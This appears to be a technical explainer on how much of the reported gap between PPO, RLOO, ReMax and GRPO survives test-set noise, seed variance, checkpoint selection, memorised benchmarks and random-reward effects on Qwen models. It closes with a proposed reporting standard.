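Many published gaps between PPO, RLOO, ReMax and GRPO are only a few points wide. Whether a gap that small is meaningful depends on the number of test problems, the number of training runs and the base model.

### How large a difference must be

If a model solves a share $p$ of problems and answers each of $n$ test problems once, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 points on a 30-problem AIME test and 2.2 points on a 500-problem test.

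This error has two sources, because another set of problems might have been easier and the model might have answered the same problems differently. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving problem $i$, and $K$ the number of responses per problem. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nK}.$$

Sampling more responses per problem reduces only the error due to chance in the responses, not the error due to the choice of problems. Suppose a model solves ten of the 30 problems 95% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 5% of the time. The choice of problems then contributes a standard error of 6.7 points, and chance in a single response per problem contributes 6.2, for a total of 9.1. Averaging 32 responses per problem cuts the 6.2 to 1.1, but the total falls only to 6.8. If the model instead always solves half the problems and never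 solves the rest, the choice of problems accounts for all 9.1 points, and extra responses don't help.

Testing both models on the same problems reduces the first term, since problems that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two such models, in points, assuming their success rates on shared problems have a correlation of 0.9.

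| | One response per problem | 32 responses per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems for each model | 12.9 | 9.6 |
| The same problems | 9.3 | 3.4 |

Each remedy helps little without the other. Even with both, a lead on AIME must be about 7 points to exceed two standard errors. Under these assumptions, VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is about three standard errors, and its 4-point lead when trained without the imitation loss is about one.

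### Variation between training runs

A large test set can measure one trained model precisely but still give little evidence about the method that produced it. The training seed affects the order of the prompts and which responses the policy samples. The policy then trains on those responses, so small early differences can grow.

The spread between seeds varies a lot between projects. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three runs per setting. The standard deviation was up to 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using search, with five seeds. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 on a test with only 125, where measurement noise adds to the real differences between runs.

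With $S$ training runs per method, the squared standard error of the difference between two methods is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{SnK},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma_{\text{diff}}$ measures how much the gap between the methods varies from problem to problem, and $s^2$ is the average sampling variance of one response. Take a $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ of 1.5 points and the same two models as in the table. One run per method, tested on 500 problems with four responses each, gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Using 5,000 problems and 32 responses lowers it only to 2.1. Training each method three times brings it down to 1.2.

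To detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of studies at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about $16\,(\sigma_{\text{seed}}/\delta)^2$ runs per method, where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 1 point, a 2-point difference requires four runs. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 5 points, a 5-point difference requires 16 runs, a 3-point difference about 44, and a 2-point difference 100. Most language-model comparisons of the four algorithms report three or fewer runs, or don't report the number.

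A few runs can be enough when the difference is very consistent. *PolicyLong* (2026), which compares two ways of building long training texts, trained models with both methods using the same three seeds. The average lead was 1.67 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 2.14. With three pairs, such an interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, compared with about 2 for a large sample, so the result was clear only because the three leads were nearly identical. But three runs can miss occasional failures. If a quarter of a method's runs collapse, there is a 42% chance that all three will succeed.

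### Earlier gains under re-evaluation

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the noise from evaluation alone. They tested nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on AIME 2024. That test has 30 problems, and independent sampling on 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the highest figures are presumably differences between the best and worst seeds. In their later results, averaged over ten evaluations, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points. They recommend at least ten evaluations on tests this small.

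The same model's AIME 2024 score also differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such effects to rounding. Small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning, even when the model always picks its most probable token. A comparison that copies a competing method's score from another paper, as VAPO did with DAPO's, therefore includes an error that more test problems would not remove.

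Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under the same setup. The table shows some of these models' accuracy, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
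| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 64.6 → 77.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but none of its three models significantly beat the starting model here. Oat-Zero, the Dr. GRPO team's model, had a published score of 43.3% on AIME 2024, based on a single answer per problem, but averaged 28.0% over ten evaluations.

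Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit to AIME 2024, because many gains on that test shrank or vanished on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero, for example, gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. The evidence is weaker for FastCuRL, whose gains on the two tests differ by 2.9 points, about one standard error from sampling alone.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with PPO, did better than SimpleRL-Zoo, trained with GRPO, on all three tests. Both started from the same model but were trained on different data, so this doesn't show which algorithm is better. The PPO model's gains held up when it was tested independently.

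### Picking the best checkpoint

Researchers often test a model repeatedly during training and report the highest score, which is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each answers 30 problems once, with the 6.2-point sampling noise from the earlier example. The best of the ten scores will be about 9.5 points too high on average. With 32 responses per problem, the excess falls to 1.7 points.

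If two methods have equally noisy scores and the same number of checkpoints, the excess mostly cancels out of the comparison. If the researchers test one method more often, its excess is larger. In this example, choosing from 50 checkpoints instead of ten adds another 4.4 points. Picking the peak also favours the less stable method, since a run that rises and then collapses can have the same peak score as one that stays at its best.

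Choosing a checkpoint is legitimate if the problems used to choose it are not in the final test. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents ran the post-training of a small Qwen model. For one of the two agents, the checkpoints selected on separate proxy tests scored 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than the final checkpoints in all five subject areas. Selection did not inflate these gains, because the benchmarks that produced the scores were not used to choose the checkpoints.

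### Qwen models that learned from random rewards

The starting model can matter more than random seeds or test-set noise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual correctness reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
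| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since a coin toss set the reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random or wrong-answer rewards.

Shao and colleagues link the gains to Qwen2.5-Math's frequent use of Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If those two accuracies had stayed fixed, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, so the increase in code use can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain.

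The paper's 2026 revision proposes clipping as the mechanism. Under random rewards, a response's advantage is unrelated to its quality, so unclipped updates average out to zero. Clipping upsets that balance. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 0.9, clipping blocks further falls below 0.72 but would block further rises only above 1.08, which a probability can't reach. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier. If this is right, a clipped algorithm could beat unclipped RLOO on a Qwen model without making better use of the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation and argues that random rewards do less harm to accurate models, because fewer of their wrong answers get rewarded by chance.

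### Memorised test problems and a later reply

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, not the team behind *It Takes Two*) offered a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Much of MATH-500 had evidently been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so on problems published after its own release.

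Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that on MATH-500, random rewards mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. They also found that the official chat template lowers the base model's initial score, so some of the apparent learning only made up for that drop.

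Memorisation probably does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards improved an OLMo model on synthetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of this model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical responses with identical random rewards. Across 16 runs on responses written by the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The starting model therefore affects the result even when the training data and rewards are the same.

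The same experiment shows that a single run can be badly misleading about the effect of random rewards. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run ended at 80%.

These findings make small leads on Qwen models hard to interpret, though they don't directly favour PPO or any critic-free method, since memorised problems raise every algorithm's score. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised accuracy by only 7.7 points more than random ones, so an algorithm could gain a few points by more quickly strengthening behaviours the model already has. Newer tests reduce the problem: on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

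### Where design choices add almost nothing

In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Xie and colleagues started from a minimal method that used one response per prompt and the raw reward, and measured how much each change added. The table shows the smallest and largest gains in test accuracy, in points, across their six combinations of model and dataset.

| Change | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
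|---|---|---|
| Train with the minimal method | 0 (OLMo, MATH) | 60 (OLMo, GSM8K) |
| Add GRPO's advantage | 0 (OLMo, MATH) | 10 (Llama, GSM8K) |
| Then use 64 responses per prompt instead of one | 4 (OLMo, MATH) | 17 (Qwen, GSM8K) |
| Use 128 prompts instead of 32, with eight responses each | −2 (Llama, GSM8K) | 5 (Qwen, GSM8K) |

The minimal method did not improve OLMo's performance on MATH, and neither did using GRPO's advantage formula. Testing only this combination would have shown no difference between advantage formulas, although the difference was large for Llama on GSM8K. Xie and colleagues don't mention repeated seeds, so some of the smaller gains could be noise.

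The 60-point gain is probably weak evidence of better reasoning. Before training, OLMo scored 0% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K but 19% on the much harder competition problems, which suggests that it wasn't giving its GSM8K answers in the required format. A method that teaches the format sooner would score far higher early in training without improving the model's mathematics.

### A reporting standard

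A comparison of PPO with critic-free methods would be much easier to trust if researchers did the following:

- Train each method with at least three seeds, and with more when the expected difference is no larger than the spread between runs. Report every run, including any that collapse.
- Test all methods on the same problems in the same setup, with at least ten responses per problem on small tests. Give a confidence interval for the difference between methods that covers variation across both problems and training runs.
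- Decide before training whether to report the last checkpoint or the best one on separate validation problems, and test every method equally often.
- Use at least two model families besides Qwen, and include a test written after the models' training data was collected. On Qwen models, add a run with random rewards for each algorithm to show how much of its gain depends on the reward being correct.
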